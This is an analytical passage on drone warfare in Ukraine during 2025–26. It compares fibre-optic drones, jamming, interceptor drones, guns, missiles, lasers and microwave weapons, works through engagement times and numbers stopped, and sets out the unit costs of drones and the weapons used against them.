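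The fibre also restricts how the pilot can fly. Sharp turns or doubling back can tangle it, and it can snag on trees or wires. If it breaks, the pilot loses control and video. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports continuing complaints from Ukrainian troops even though output and range had increased. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes Ukraine's attempt to exploit this weakness in Russian drones with a fence-like device that snags and cuts the fibres.

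Used fibre stays on the ground and shines in sunlight. One soldier told The Kyiv Independent that the strands can lead the enemy to the launch site, so crews should move often. Defenders can still shoot down a fibre-optic drone or catch it in a net, and an American microwave weapon has disabled one in a test.

Estimates of how many drones use fibre vary:

| Date of estimate | Ukraine | Russia | Source |
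|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | About 10% of drone production | 15 to 30% of use in some sectors | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| April 2026 | 32% of drones | 24% of drones | StrategyPage |
| September 2026 | 70% of drones used by the National Guard | No figure | Vivdych |

The April figures come from StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), which does not explain how it obtained them. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about 8% of the 4.5 million drones of all types in OSW's forecast, but 19% of its forecast for FPV drones alone.

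The share was also rising quickly. By April 2026, in less than four months, the military had received over 92% of its total for 2025. That is at least 86,000 a month, up from 31,000. The 10% figure is therefore probably too low for Ukraine by late 2026, though one service's 70% cannot be applied to the whole army.

### The contest over Kyiv

Jamming of the Shahed and Russian countermeasures have gone through several rounds in two years. In late 2024 Ukraine was diverting many of the drones by disrupting their satellite navigation. During 2025 Russia fitted them with 16-element antennas to resist jamming, and by September it was also flying Geran-2s by radio over a mesh link, which keeps them under control even when satellite navigation fails.

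Ukraine responded in Kyiv with a "dome", a network of jammers at hundreds of sites that blocks the mesh signals. Safronov (2026) reported the project on 2 November in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*. Serhiy Beskrestnov, now an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said crews had only a few weeks to do much of the work and that the dome forced Russia to pause and upgrade its drones.

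Russia already had another method. Murdoch (2026) had reported on 11 October, in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, that some Gerans could navigate without an outside signal by comparing the ground with stored images.

On 2 December, Beskrestnov said that one dome now protected Kyiv against satellite-guided Shaheds and another against radio-controlled ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. He added that drones with autonomous guidance were still hitting the city "practically 'at random'". Attacks on Kyiv that day killed at least nine people and injured 49. Making a drone less accurate may save a power station, but over a large city the drone is still likely to hit something. Ukraine has to shoot these drones down, and it depends on imported missiles to do so.

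## Guns, missiles and interceptor drones

Ukraine uses several kinds of weapon to shoot down drones that jamming cannot stop, because no single kind works against drones at every distance, height and speed. The figures for reach are approximate.

| Weapon | Reach | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles | Over 100 km against high-flying aircraft | Ballistic missiles and aircraft |
| Medium-range missiles such as IRIS-T | 40 km | Cruise missiles and some drones |
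| Fighters | Hundreds of kilometres from base | Cruise missiles and jet-powered Shaheds |
| Helicopters and light aircraft | Tens of kilometres or more from base | Propeller-driven drones |
| Interceptor drones | 10 to 25 km | Propeller-driven Shaheds and reconnaissance drones |
| Gun vehicles such as the Gepard | 4 km | Low-flying drones and cruise missiles |
| Mobile fire groups with machine guns | 1 to 2 km | Low, slow drones |

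### Missiles and aircraft

Patriot, an American system, is Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles. It can also destroy a Shahed, but doing so uses a missile that Ukraine may need against a ballistic missile, which few other weapons can stop. According to Just Security, Ukraine used about 700 PAC-3s, the most advanced Patriot missiles, in four months of the winter of 2025–26, while Lockheed Martin built only about 600 in a year. Ukraine was using them about three and a half times as fast as the company made them. Patriot's long range is little help against a low-flying drone, which stays below the radar's horizon until it is about 50 kilometres away.

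Germany's IRIS-T can engage cruise missiles and some drones, but Ukraine wants more missiles for it too, according to *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

Fighter jets can fly to the drones and easily outrun even the jet-powered ones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December 2026 that F-16s shoot down 40% of all jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If F-16s accounted for the same share of the 2,688 that Ukraine claimed to have stopped in October, they shot down about 35 a day.

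At the start of October, many of Ukraine's F-16s were out of service awaiting repairs, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Drapatyi said the F-16s and Ukraine's Soviet-designed MiGs were both short of air-to-air missiles. Russia also sends small groups of jet-powered drones to different regions, so the few available aircraft must cover a wide area.

Aircraft can save some of their missiles by firing laser-guided rockets at drones instead. The American APKWS kit adds guidance to an unguided rocket. The aircraft keeps a laser pointed at the drone, and the rocket steers towards the reflected light. Ukrainian F-16s carried these rockets by late 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. A British Typhoon fighter hit a ground target with one in an April 2026 test and could carry 14 alongside its usual missiles. But the rockets have a much shorter range than air-to-air missiles, cloud can block the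 laser, and demand from the Middle East and Europe has already strained supplies.

Slower aircraft can still catch a propeller-driven Shahed. Ukrainian helicopters shot down 379 attack drones in March 2026, according to Gwara Media. Crews have also shot down drones from Yak-52 training aircraft, A-22 ultralights and an An-28 utility plane with an infrared sensor and a minigun, a fast-firing rotary machine gun. These aircraft are much cheaper to fly than fighters, but their crews have to get close to an explosive-laden drone, often in the dark, and some Shaheds now carry air-to-air missiles. None of these aircraft is fast enough to chase a jet-powered drone.

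### Guns

The Gepard, a German tracked vehicle with two 35-millimetre cannon, has its own radars and a computer that works out where to aim. A low-flying drone that passes directly overhead stays in range for about 2 minutes 40 seconds at 180 km/h, but for less than a minute at 500 km/h. A drone at an altitude of 5 kilometres is always out of range. Each Gepard protects only a small area, and Ukraine has received only dozens of them.

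Mobile fire groups, which use machine guns mounted on trucks, are far more numerous. Gunners have to aim well ahead of the target because a heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly a second and a half to travel a kilometre. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed moves 75 metres, and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h moves more than 200. Katola reported that a crew may have six seconds to react. The jet-powered drone covers more than 800 metres in those six seconds.

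Ukraine has also begun to use ground robots against these drones. The 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says one of its robots shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A robot can wait under a likely route without putting a crew at risk, but a single kill reported by the unit itself is weak evidence that the method works regularly.

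### How an interceptor drone reaches its target

Interceptor drones reach much farther than machine guns and cost far less than missiles. The best-known Ukrainian types are Wild Hornets' Sting and SkyFall's P1-Sun, both small electric quadcopters that a pilot steers by camera. The American Merops is a small winged drone driven by a propeller. Raytheon's Coyote, which the US Army uses to protect bases and vehicles, has a small jet engine.

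An interception usually starts with radar, because the interceptor's camera cannot find a distant drone. Suppose a radar next to the crew detects a Shahed 15 kilometres away, flying straight towards them at 180 km/h. If the crew needs a minute to confirm the target and launch, the Shahed is 12 kilometres away when the interceptor takes off. The pilot climbs towards the Shahed's expected path, using the radar track on a tablet. At 300 km/h, the interceptor would meet the Shahed after another minute and a half, about 7.5 kilometres from the crew. If the Shahed is flying at 2,000 metres, the interceptor has to climb at about 22 metres a second to reach it in that time.

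Next the pilot has to find the Shahed on camera. With the 60-degree view and 1,920-pixel image from the earlier example, a drone with a three-metre wingspan is five pixels wide at a distance of one kilometre. On a thermal camera with an image 640 pixels across, it would be less than two pixels wide. An error of a few hundred metres in the radar track can therefore leave the pilot searching the wrong part of the sky.

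The pilot usually turns the interceptor to approach a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. The interceptor then closes slowly enough for the pilot to correct the aim before ramming the Shahed or setting off a small charge beside it. A hit also destroys the interceptor. After a miss, the pilot can try again if the battery lasts. If the interceptor never finds its target, the crew can recover and reuse some types.

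Ukraine also uses electronic warfare and artificial intelligence to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This gives interceptor crews a better chance of being in the right place.

### Why a jet is so hard to catch

An interceptor chasing a drone from behind closes the gap at the difference between their speeds. At 300 km/h, it gains on a 180 km/h Shahed at 120 km/h and needs two and a half minutes to close a gap of 5 kilometres. When the two fly towards each other, the gap closes at the sum of their speeds.

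| Interceptor's speed | Target's speed | Chase from 5 km behind | Last kilometre from behind | Last kilometre head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/h | 180 km/h | 2 min 30 s | 30 s | 7.5 s |
| 300 km/h | 500 km/h | Impossible | – | 4.5 s |
| 300 km/h | 650 km/h | Impossible | – | 3.8 s |
| 600 km/h | 500 km/h | 3 min | 36 s | 3.3 s |
| 600 km/h | 650 km/h | Impossible | – | 2.9 s |

A pilot steering an interceptor head-on at a 650 km/h jet drone has less than four seconds to aim once the target is a kilometre away, and at that distance it is only a few pixels wide on the screen. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, the two drones are already about 50 metres closer together than they appear. If the interceptor misses and is slower than the target, it cannot turn round and catch up.

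An interceptor that is faster than a jet can catch it from behind, but the chase may be long. At 600 km/h, the interceptor would fly 30 kilometres to close a 5-kilometre gap on a jet flying at 500 km/h, and the jet would get 25 kilometres closer to its target in that time.

Early warning can matter as much as speed. In the earlier example, a jet flying at 500 km/h would be only 6.7 kilometres away when the interceptor took off. The two would meet 30 seconds later, so the interceptor would have to climb at nearly 70 metres a second to reach a height of 2,000 metres in time. A warning when the jet was 50 kilometres away would give the crew six minutes before it passed overhead.

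Interceptors' chances against jet-powered drones depend heavily on how fast the drones fly on their way to the target. Estimates range from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's 400 km/h or so to the 450 to 500 km/h given by the member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). He says the drones accelerate to as much as 650 km/h as they close in. If he is right, interceptors have a better chance along the route than over the city, provided that radar detects the drones early enough.

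### How many drones interceptors shoot down

Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. That is about one drone destroyed for every four sorties.

Ukraine's interceptor drone sorties and kills both rose by almost 55% in March, with kills passing 2,300, according to LB.ua's *Interceptor drone success surges as Ukraine doubles down on counter-UAV operations* (2026). The success rate therefore stayed at about 24%, and the additional kills came from flying more sorties. The rate counts every sortie, including those in which the pilot never found a target or someone else shot it down first. Some interceptors return, so Ukraine may lose fewer than four for each kill.

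Fedorov, then defence minister, gave a far higher total for March, saying interceptors had destroyed more than 33,000 drones, twice as many as in February, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian interceptor drones destroy over 33,000 enemy UAVs in March* (2026). The roughly 9,800 sorties implied by Syrskyi's figures could not have produced that many kills. Fedorov's total includes smaller drones used near the front, such as the Molniya attack drone and Zala reconnaissance drones, so the two men were probably counting different operations. Dividing Fedorov's kills by Syrskyi's sorties would therefore not give a meaningful success rate.

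Syrskyi also said interceptors accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv and its outskirts in February. The share was probably lower across the country. In May interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 drones, according to Texty, while the defences stopped about 6,900 long-range drones in total, by Welsch's count. Interceptors therefore stopped about half of the long-range drones if those were their only targets, and fewer if Texty's figure includes reconnaissance drones.

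Manufacturers' claims deserve more caution. According to Warrior Maven, Wild Hornets says on its website that the Sting accounts for around 70%, or even 100%, of kills on certain days, but figures from selected days do not show its usual share. The same article credits the P1-Sun with downing more than 3,000 Shaheds in 2026. That is possible given the military's monthly totals, but those totals are not broken down by interceptor type.

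Indirect evidence also suggests that interceptors helped. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, the number of places Russian drones reportedly hit fell from 979 in October 2025 to 515 in March 2026, while Ukraine was putting far more interceptors into service.

### The reversal and recovery in 2026

Jet-powered Shaheds undid much of that progress over the summer. Vivdych (2026) argued in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that they threaten the cheap defences that keep Ukraine's missile defences affordable, though they do not defeat the missile defences themselves. If an interceptor drone cannot catch a target, Ukraine may have to use a missile or send up a fighter jet.

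Ukraine's defences have since recovered, though not fully. By official count, the share of jet-powered drones they stopped rose from 57% in late September to 77% in one week of late November. On 6 December Drapatyi put it at 80% or more. That still left about 20 in every 100 getting through, down from 43, which he called "a bloody awful situation for us". His 80% was a round figure given at a press conference, so the rise from 77% may not reflect a real improvement.

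The newest jet-powered Shaheds may be harder to stop than the average. In late October, the General Staff said Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60% of Geran-4s, and 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). The October rate for all types of jet-powered Shahed was 66%.

New interceptors contributed to the recovery but probably don't account for most of it. On 21 August the defence ministry announced that the Alexa Spatium, a Ukrainian jet-powered interceptor, had entered service. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), it can return and fly again if it does not engage a target, and can also attack helicopters and ground targets. Wild Hornets' Sting S had shot down its first jet-powered drones by late September. Safronov's *1020th Brigade's Jet Drone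 Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h* (2026) reports that in October the brigade used a jet-powered interceptor to shoot down a Geran-5 flying at 430 km/h.

But interceptor numbers were still small. By the end of August Ukraine had field-tested four interceptors against jet-powered drones, and its defence minister wanted to build thousands, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026). In late September officials said the new models were not yet ready for mass production, and manufacturers estimated that building enough of them and training the pilots could take up to six months. Aircraft and missiles were making most of the interceptions then, and the F-16s' 40% share suggests that aircraft were still making many of them in December.

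### Would cheap missiles do the job better?

Because jets are hard to catch, some analysts have questioned the whole idea of interceptor drones. In *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War*, published in War on the Rocks in May 2026, before the summer's surge, Goncharuk (2026) argued that propellers impose a physical limit on speed and altitude that better engineering cannot remove. He estimated that Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptors reach about 450 km/h and the new jet-powered Shaheds about 740 km/h. At those speeds, pilots could no longer chase the jets from behind, and head-on approaches would hit much less often.

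Goncharuk wants NATO countries to develop small missiles that can find their own targets and cost about as much as the drones they destroy. He says the main parts already exist, including small sensors and solid-fuel rocket motors. Propeller drones and ground robots would still be useful for carrying two to ten of these missiles to where they are needed. He expects cheap missiles to become more common in attack too, and cites Russia's Banderol, a low-cost cruise missile. Consistent with this, Ukraine's defences stopped 86 Banderols in September and 143 in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

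A senior engineer on a Ukrainian interceptor programme took the opposite view, telling the Kyiv Independent in August that the speed of the jets was "an engineering problem, to which there's an engineering solution". He said his team already had prototypes that were fast enough to engage them and cost little more than its current models. He also argued that Ukraine could not rely on expensive, mostly Western missiles, because the West makes too few of them.

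Both men have a professional interest in the answer, since Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, and the anonymous engineer builds interceptors. Goncharuk's geometry is right for a jet at full speed, but his figure for its top speed is higher than the 600 to 650 km/h Ukrainian sources usually give, and the jets often cruise more slowly. He acknowledges that propeller-driven interceptors have had some success against jets flying at about 300 km/h.

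The missile he proposes also does not exist yet at the price he wants. He acknowledges that missiles are harder to make than drones, their sensors have to work at much higher speeds, export rules slow down new companies, and few engineers have the right experience. Ukraine can already build propeller-driven interceptors in large numbers.

Ukraine also still needs its propeller-driven interceptors. Russia continues to launch thousands of propeller-driven Shaheds, and Drapatyi says Ukraine stops 95 to 100% of them, depending on the weather. If Ukraine gave up the interceptors that help achieve this, Russia could go back to sending more of the slower drones. Against the jets, the two proposals are similar, since Rakhmanin says a good turbojet interceptor would be "something akin to a small cruise missile". Faster interceptors, whether called drones or missiles, will probably replace propeller-driven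 ones against jets, while the older type stays in use against slower targets.

### Too few pilots, radars and engines

Flying an interceptor at 300 km/h is much harder than flying a camera drone. Kryzhanivska, quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems, says Ukraine does not have enough pilots trained to do it. The magazine compares the skill needed in the last seconds to that of a fighter pilot. Training more pilots takes experienced drone operators away from other units that also need them. Software that takes over the final approach could ease the shortage.

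Russia launched 2,500 drones between 11 and 17 May 2026, or about 360 a day. Stopping them all with interceptor drones alone, at February's rate of one kill for every four sorties, would take more than 1,400 sorties a day, over six times February's average. Crews would also have to be in the right places, since many of the drones arrive together.

Interceptor crews also need accurate radar tracks. Ukraine controls roughly 480,000 square kilometres, and covering that area with radars that reach 15 kilometres would take nearly 700 of them, even without overlap. Larger radars would need fewer sites, though the horizon limits how far apart they can stand. Units can make better use of existing radars by sharing data. In a study of the defence of Israel, the American think tank FPRI (2025) argued that stopping large raids depends more on shared data and standard equipment than on a cheap interceptor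 alone.

Production is a smaller problem for the older interceptors. Ukraine made 40,000 of them in January 2026, and President Zelenskyy said it could make 2,000 a day with enough money, according to Euromaidan Press's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. January's output was more than six times the number of sorties that Syrskyi reported for February. Some of the remaining drones may have gone to front-line units, training or storage, but the comparison suggests that Ukraine was not short of them.

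Jet-powered interceptors need turbojet engines. Rakhmanin says Ukraine can make these only in small quantities, while Russia has at least two plants and can also buy cheap Chinese engines that Ukraine cannot get. Good engines and guidance systems are expensive, so even a successful interceptor could cost more than the drone it destroys.

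## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and microwave weapons damage a drone with a beam of energy, so they don't need interceptor pilots or jet engines. Karr and Trebes (2024), who both used to direct the Pentagon's work on these weapons, recall in *The new laser weapons* an old joke among gun and missile designers that such devices are "the weapons of tomorrow, and always will be". In November 2026 a Ukrainian laser brought down a jet-powered Shahed.

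### How a laser stops a drone

A camera tracks the drone while a movable mirror keeps the laser beam on one spot. The spot heats up until the skin burns through and a control surface, the engine or the electronics fail. A beam of about 1 watt is enough to dazzle an infrared sensor, but a basic Shahed has no such sensor and would keep flying.

The time needed follows from the energy it takes to melt the skin:

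time on target = 2 × energy to melt 1 cm³ × spot area × skin thickness ÷ power reaching the spot

Karr and Trebes include the factor of 2 as a rough allowance for reflection, heat spreading away from the spot, and losses in the air. Melting a cubic centimetre of aluminium takes about 2.8 kilojoules, while the same volume of hard plastic takes 0.7. The spot's width is about 3 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter, and the best lasers put two-thirds of their power inside it.

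Take a 4-kilowatt laser with a 10-centimetre mirror, a wavelength of one thousandth of a millimetre and a drone skin 2 millimetres thick:

| Distance | Spot width | Time for aluminium | Time for plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 1.5 cm | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |
| 1 km | 3 cm | 3 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 km | 6 cm | 12 s | 3 s |
| 3 km | 9 cm | 27 s | 7 s |

Doubling the distance quadruples the time a laser needs to melt through a target. The estimates for longer burns are probably too low, because more heat escapes during them. More power and a wider mirror shorten the time considerably. Karr and Trebes estimate that a 300-kilowatt laser with a half-metre mirror could melt through a centimetre of aluminium 20 kilometres away in about 2.5 seconds.

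A laser's effect also depends on steady aim, as well as power, beam quality, distance and the atmosphere, according to NDU Press (2020). Turbulent air spreads the beam, and Israel's Iron Beam corrects the distortion with adaptive optics, which are mirrors that change shape, according to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026). These mirrors can't help much against cloud or fog, whose droplets scatter the light before it reaches the drone.

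### How many drones one laser can stop

Makers often say that a laser has an "infinite magazine". Laser Wars' *The Myth of the ‘Infinite Magazine’* replies that lasers run out of time instead, since a single beam can heat only one drone at once. For drones that arrive together and fly straight at the laser:

number stopped = (range ÷ drone speed + switching time) ÷ (time on target + switching time), rounded down

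Suppose a laser reaches 3 kilometres, needs 5 seconds to stop each drone and takes 2 seconds to switch to the next. Drones flying at 50 metres a second, the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, are in range for 60 seconds. The laser can stop eight of them in that time, which takes 54 seconds including the switches. At 180 metres a second, close to a jet-powered Shahed's top speed, the drones are in range for less than 17 seconds, and the laser can stop only two.

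| Case | Stopped at 50 m/s | Stopped at 180 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds on target | 8 | 2 |
| Twice the power, so 2.5 seconds | 13 | 4 |
| Haze, so 10 seconds | 5 | 1 |
| Two lasers, 5 seconds each | 16 | 4 |

Sometimes 50 drones arrive over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. To stop them, a defender would need at least four of these lasers covering the same stretch of sky. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the laser works as quickly at 3 kilometres as at close range. The eighth propeller-driven drone is also only 300 metres away when the laser disables it, so its wreckage and warhead may still hit something.

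Lasers also have to cool down. The US Army's draft requirements for its next laser allow up to four minutes to recover fully after a series of shots. The Australian company Electro Optic Systems says its 150-kilowatt Apollo can fire without limit on external power and complete more than 200 engagements on its own supply.

### How a microwave weapon differs

A microwave weapon sends out powerful pulses of radio waves that disrupt or burn out a drone's circuits. The pulses can enter through the drone's antenna or leak in through gaps and wiring. Because of the second path, they can also disable drones that jamming cannot stop, such as a fibre-optic drone or a Shahed that no longer uses any radio signals.

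A microwave weapon's beam is far wider than a laser's. By the spot formula, a laser with a half-metre mirror lights up a circle 6 millimetres across at a distance of 1 kilometre. At the same distance, a 3-gigahertz microwave weapon with a 2-metre antenna would cover a circle about 150 metres across, enough for a whole group of drones. But for the same power, each square centimetre would receive roughly 600 million times less energy, so the weapon cannot melt anything and depends on electronics being delicate.

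Microwave beams spread as they travel, which keeps their range short. Doubling the range takes four times the power. Cloud and rain weaken microwaves much less than they do laser light. Armies keep most details secret, so few figures for the range of these weapons are public.

A wide beam can also hit the wrong equipment. A friendly interceptor drone flying among the attacking drones would be just as exposed, and nearby radios or vehicles might be too. Crews would have to clear friendly drones from the beam's path before firing, which is hard when interceptors are chasing the same attackers.

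### Microwave weapons in tests

The best-known high-power microwave weapon is Leonidas, made by the American company Epirus. Its flat panel of transistors steers the beam electronically, without turning the antenna. The US Army received its first prototype in 2023 (Judson, 2023, *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*). In August 2025 Leonidas defeated 49 drones in a single engagement, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, and that December it disabled a fibre-optic drone at an American government test site.

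The second result matters more for Ukraine because so many fibre-optic drones now fly there. The figure of 49 is hard to interpret without knowing how far away the drones were and how closely they flew, because a tight group inside one beam is much easier to hit than the same number coming from several directions. The US Marines have ordered a new vehicle-mounted Epirus weapon, according to Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System*.

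Turkey's Aselsan has reported a similar result with Ejderha, a weapon that uses vacuum tubes. According to *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (Morales, 2026), it stopped 51 drones at once.

Another way to overcome the short range is to fly the weapon to the drones. In February 2026 Raytheon's Coyote Block 3 Non-Kinetic defeated several drone swarms in a US Army exercise, and the crew then recovered it for reuse. Raytheon has not confirmed that the Coyote carries a microwave weapon, though Inside Unmanned Systems says this is widely reported. Lockheed Martin claims that its rival design, the MORFIUS X-Rotor, can disable more than 50 drones per mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*.

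All of these results come from tests or from the makers. Lasers have at least some record in combat.

### Lasers in combat

Israel has the longest record with laser weapons. Early versions of Iron Beam, a laser developed by the Israeli company Rafael, shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in October 2024, and Rafael later published film of one interception. Israel's defence ministry said in 2025 that the laser had reached "full operational maturity", and the military received its first complete system that December.

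Iron Beam played little part in the war with Iran in early 2026. The Israeli military acknowledged in March that it was not using the laser regularly, and the air force said in May that it would need 14 batteries to make a real difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. Zomer (2026) reported in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* that a senior defence official said in August that the one system delivered was still not operational. Rafael said the system needed adjustments, which the company's chairman had earlier expected to take only days. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel was making good progress on building more systems by November, but the newspaper's sources thought Iron Beam might still need years to overtake Iron Dome, Israel's short-range missile defence.

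Ukraine's first filmed success came with a much smaller weapon, Blysk, a 4-kilowatt laser with a range of about 1 kilometre, built by the Ukrainian company Carmine Sky. It went on duty in Kyiv at the start of November 2026 but hit nothing at first because of cloud and fog, according to h.ua's *Українська лазерна система Blysk збила реактивний дрон «Герань»* (2026). On 25 November Serhiy Beskrestnov announced that it had shot down a jet-powered Shahed near an important infrastructure site.

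He called this a world first. Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*, accepts the claim only for this type of drone, since Israel had already used lasers in combat. He identifies the target from the film as almost certainly a Geran-4. A drone flying at 500 km/h directly over the laser would cross its 2-kilometre field of fire in about 14 seconds, so Blysk must have downed the target quickly.

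Blysk made one kill in a month when Russia launched more than 6,400 long-range drones. Its 1-kilometre range is too short to reach a jet drone cruising several kilometres up, so it has to be placed beside the drone's target and can hit the drone only once it descends.

In 2024 the US Army sent four Stryker armoured vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East for soldiers to try out. Breaking Defense's *Army soldiers not impressed with Strykers outfitted with 50-kilowatt lasers* describes their first feedback as "not overwhelmingly positive". Laser Wars' *The US Military’s Laser Weapon Wake-Up Call* lists heat and reliability among the problems.

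CSIS had recommended the Stryker laser as a candidate for Ukraine. But in June 2025 the US Army disarmed the prototypes and gave one to a training museum, and it has dropped plans to adopt the design, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Army now wants lasers that crews can move between vehicles (Trevithick, 2026, *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons It Can Put On "Any Vehicle"*). The first could be ready by early 2028 (Bernstein, 2026, *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*).

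The US military says it has used lasers against drones in the Middle East, but Cazalet considers American claims of combat use unverified because no footage accompanied them. Britain has test-fired its DragonFire laser in the Hebrides, off Scotland. Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* that several prominent Ukrainians have asked Britain to try it in Ukraine.

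### Does a shot really cost a few dollars?

Rafael's Iron Beam is supposed to stop a drone for a few shekels. The American company AeroVironment claims less than $5 a shot for its LOCUST X3, and Carmine Sky's technical director, Ruslan Dumbadze, puts Blysk at $1 to $20, according to 24 Канал's *Чи видно і чути український бойовий лазер Blysk, який збиває російські дрони*.

These figures are believable as running costs. A 50-kilowatt laser that fires for 5 seconds puts out 250 kilojoules. Electric lasers turn at least two-thirds of their power into heat, so the shot takes about 750 kilojoules of electricity, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours. That costs a few cents from the grid and not much more from a generator. The makers' figures are high enough to also include some wear, though 24 Канал notes that Dumbadze's estimate has no breakdown.

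The main expense is the equipment. While firing, that laser draws at least 150 kilowatts and has to get rid of 100 kilowatts of heat, so it needs batteries or a large generator, a cooling system and people to maintain them, as well as the tracking camera and mirror. Carmine Sky has not disclosed Blysk's price. If a larger laser cost $10 million, lasted ten years and took another $500,000 a year to run, the cost per drone shot down would be $150,000 at ten drones a year and $3,000 at 500 a year.

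Most lasers would be nearer the first case if a country tried to spread them evenly. The table shows how many it would take to cover the roughly 480,000 square kilometres that Ukraine controls, without any overlap:

| Laser | Range | Area covered | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blysk | 1 km | 3 km² | About 153,000 |
| Laser in the capacity example | 3 km | 28 km² | About 17,000 |
| Iron Beam | 10 km | 314 km² | About 1,500 |

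Even 1,500 lasers would cost $15 billion at $10 million each, and a large raid could still overwhelm any one of them. Israel is far smaller, but 14 circles with a 10-kilometre radius would cover only about a fifth of it. Zomer suggests that the price of each system and the number needed may help explain why the ministry had not ordered more by August.

Westman, an engineer who has worked on AeroVironment's lasers, argues that lasers make a layered defence cheaper and let it keep firing for longer, even in bad weather. Makers do not promise to cover a country with lasers alone. AeroVironment says it designed the LOCUST X3 to be easy to build and repair, which addresses the Army's main complaint about earlier models. Dumbadze considers a Blysk shot cheaper than using a machine gun.

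The argument about layers is sound, but Blysk's first weeks in Kyiv are evidence against the argument about weather. Lasers make most sense at a fixed site that Russia attacks repeatedly, such as a power station, because they would fire often enough there to justify their price. The site would still need guns and interceptors for cloudy nights, and the lasers would need their own power supply in case a drone got through and cut the electricity.

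## What it costs to attack and to defend

Russia builds a propeller-driven Shahed for tens of thousands of dollars, while a Patriot missile that can destroy it costs over $4 million. Many officials and economists conclude from such comparisons that defenders are losing economically even when they shoot down most of the drones. Whether they are right depends partly on what the drones would otherwise have destroyed and on how fast factories can replace the missiles.

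### Unit prices

American missile prices are the most reliable, because the government publishes its orders. The Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* lists the number of missiles in the 2027 budget request and their total cost, which together give an average price. GovConWire's *5 Highlights From the Army’s Massive FY 2027 C-sUAS Request* gives the quantity and total cost for the Coyote Block 2, the version with an explosive warhead.

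Drone prices are rougher estimates. Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer, mentions a $500 drone in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, which covers attacks up to December 2024, gives the $35,000 figure for a propeller-driven Shahed. *Expensive But Effective?* (Lazăr, 2026) gives a price for the jet-powered type.

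| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone of the FPV class | About $500 | Undated | Modern War Institute |
| Propeller-driven Shahed, usual range | $20,000 to $50,000 | 2026 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Propeller-driven Shahed, middle estimate | $35,000 | 2024 | CSIS |
| Jet-powered Shahed | About €180,000 | November 2026 | Lazăr |
| Propeller-driven interceptor drone | Low thousands of dollars | 2026 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
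| APKWS guided rocket | About $35,000, of which the guidance kit is $15,000 to $20,000 | 2025 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Coyote Block 2 | About $139,000 | 2027 request | GovConWire |
| AIM-9X, a short-range air-to-air missile | About $620,000 | 2027 request | Department of War |
| AMRAAM, a longer-range air-to-air missile | About $1.58 million | 2027 request | Department of War |
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot missile | About $4.36 million | 2027 request | Department of War |

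The Patriot figure also covers engineering, software and support for missiles already in service, which may be why Small Wars Journal gives $3.9 million and Korte (2026), in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, about $4 million. The price also depends on the size of the order. The average price per missile was $4.67 million in 2025, when the United States bought only 194. Prices have become very close at the cheap end of the market, where Livingstone (2026), in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, found makers of interceptor drones undercutting each other by thousands of dollars instead of millions.

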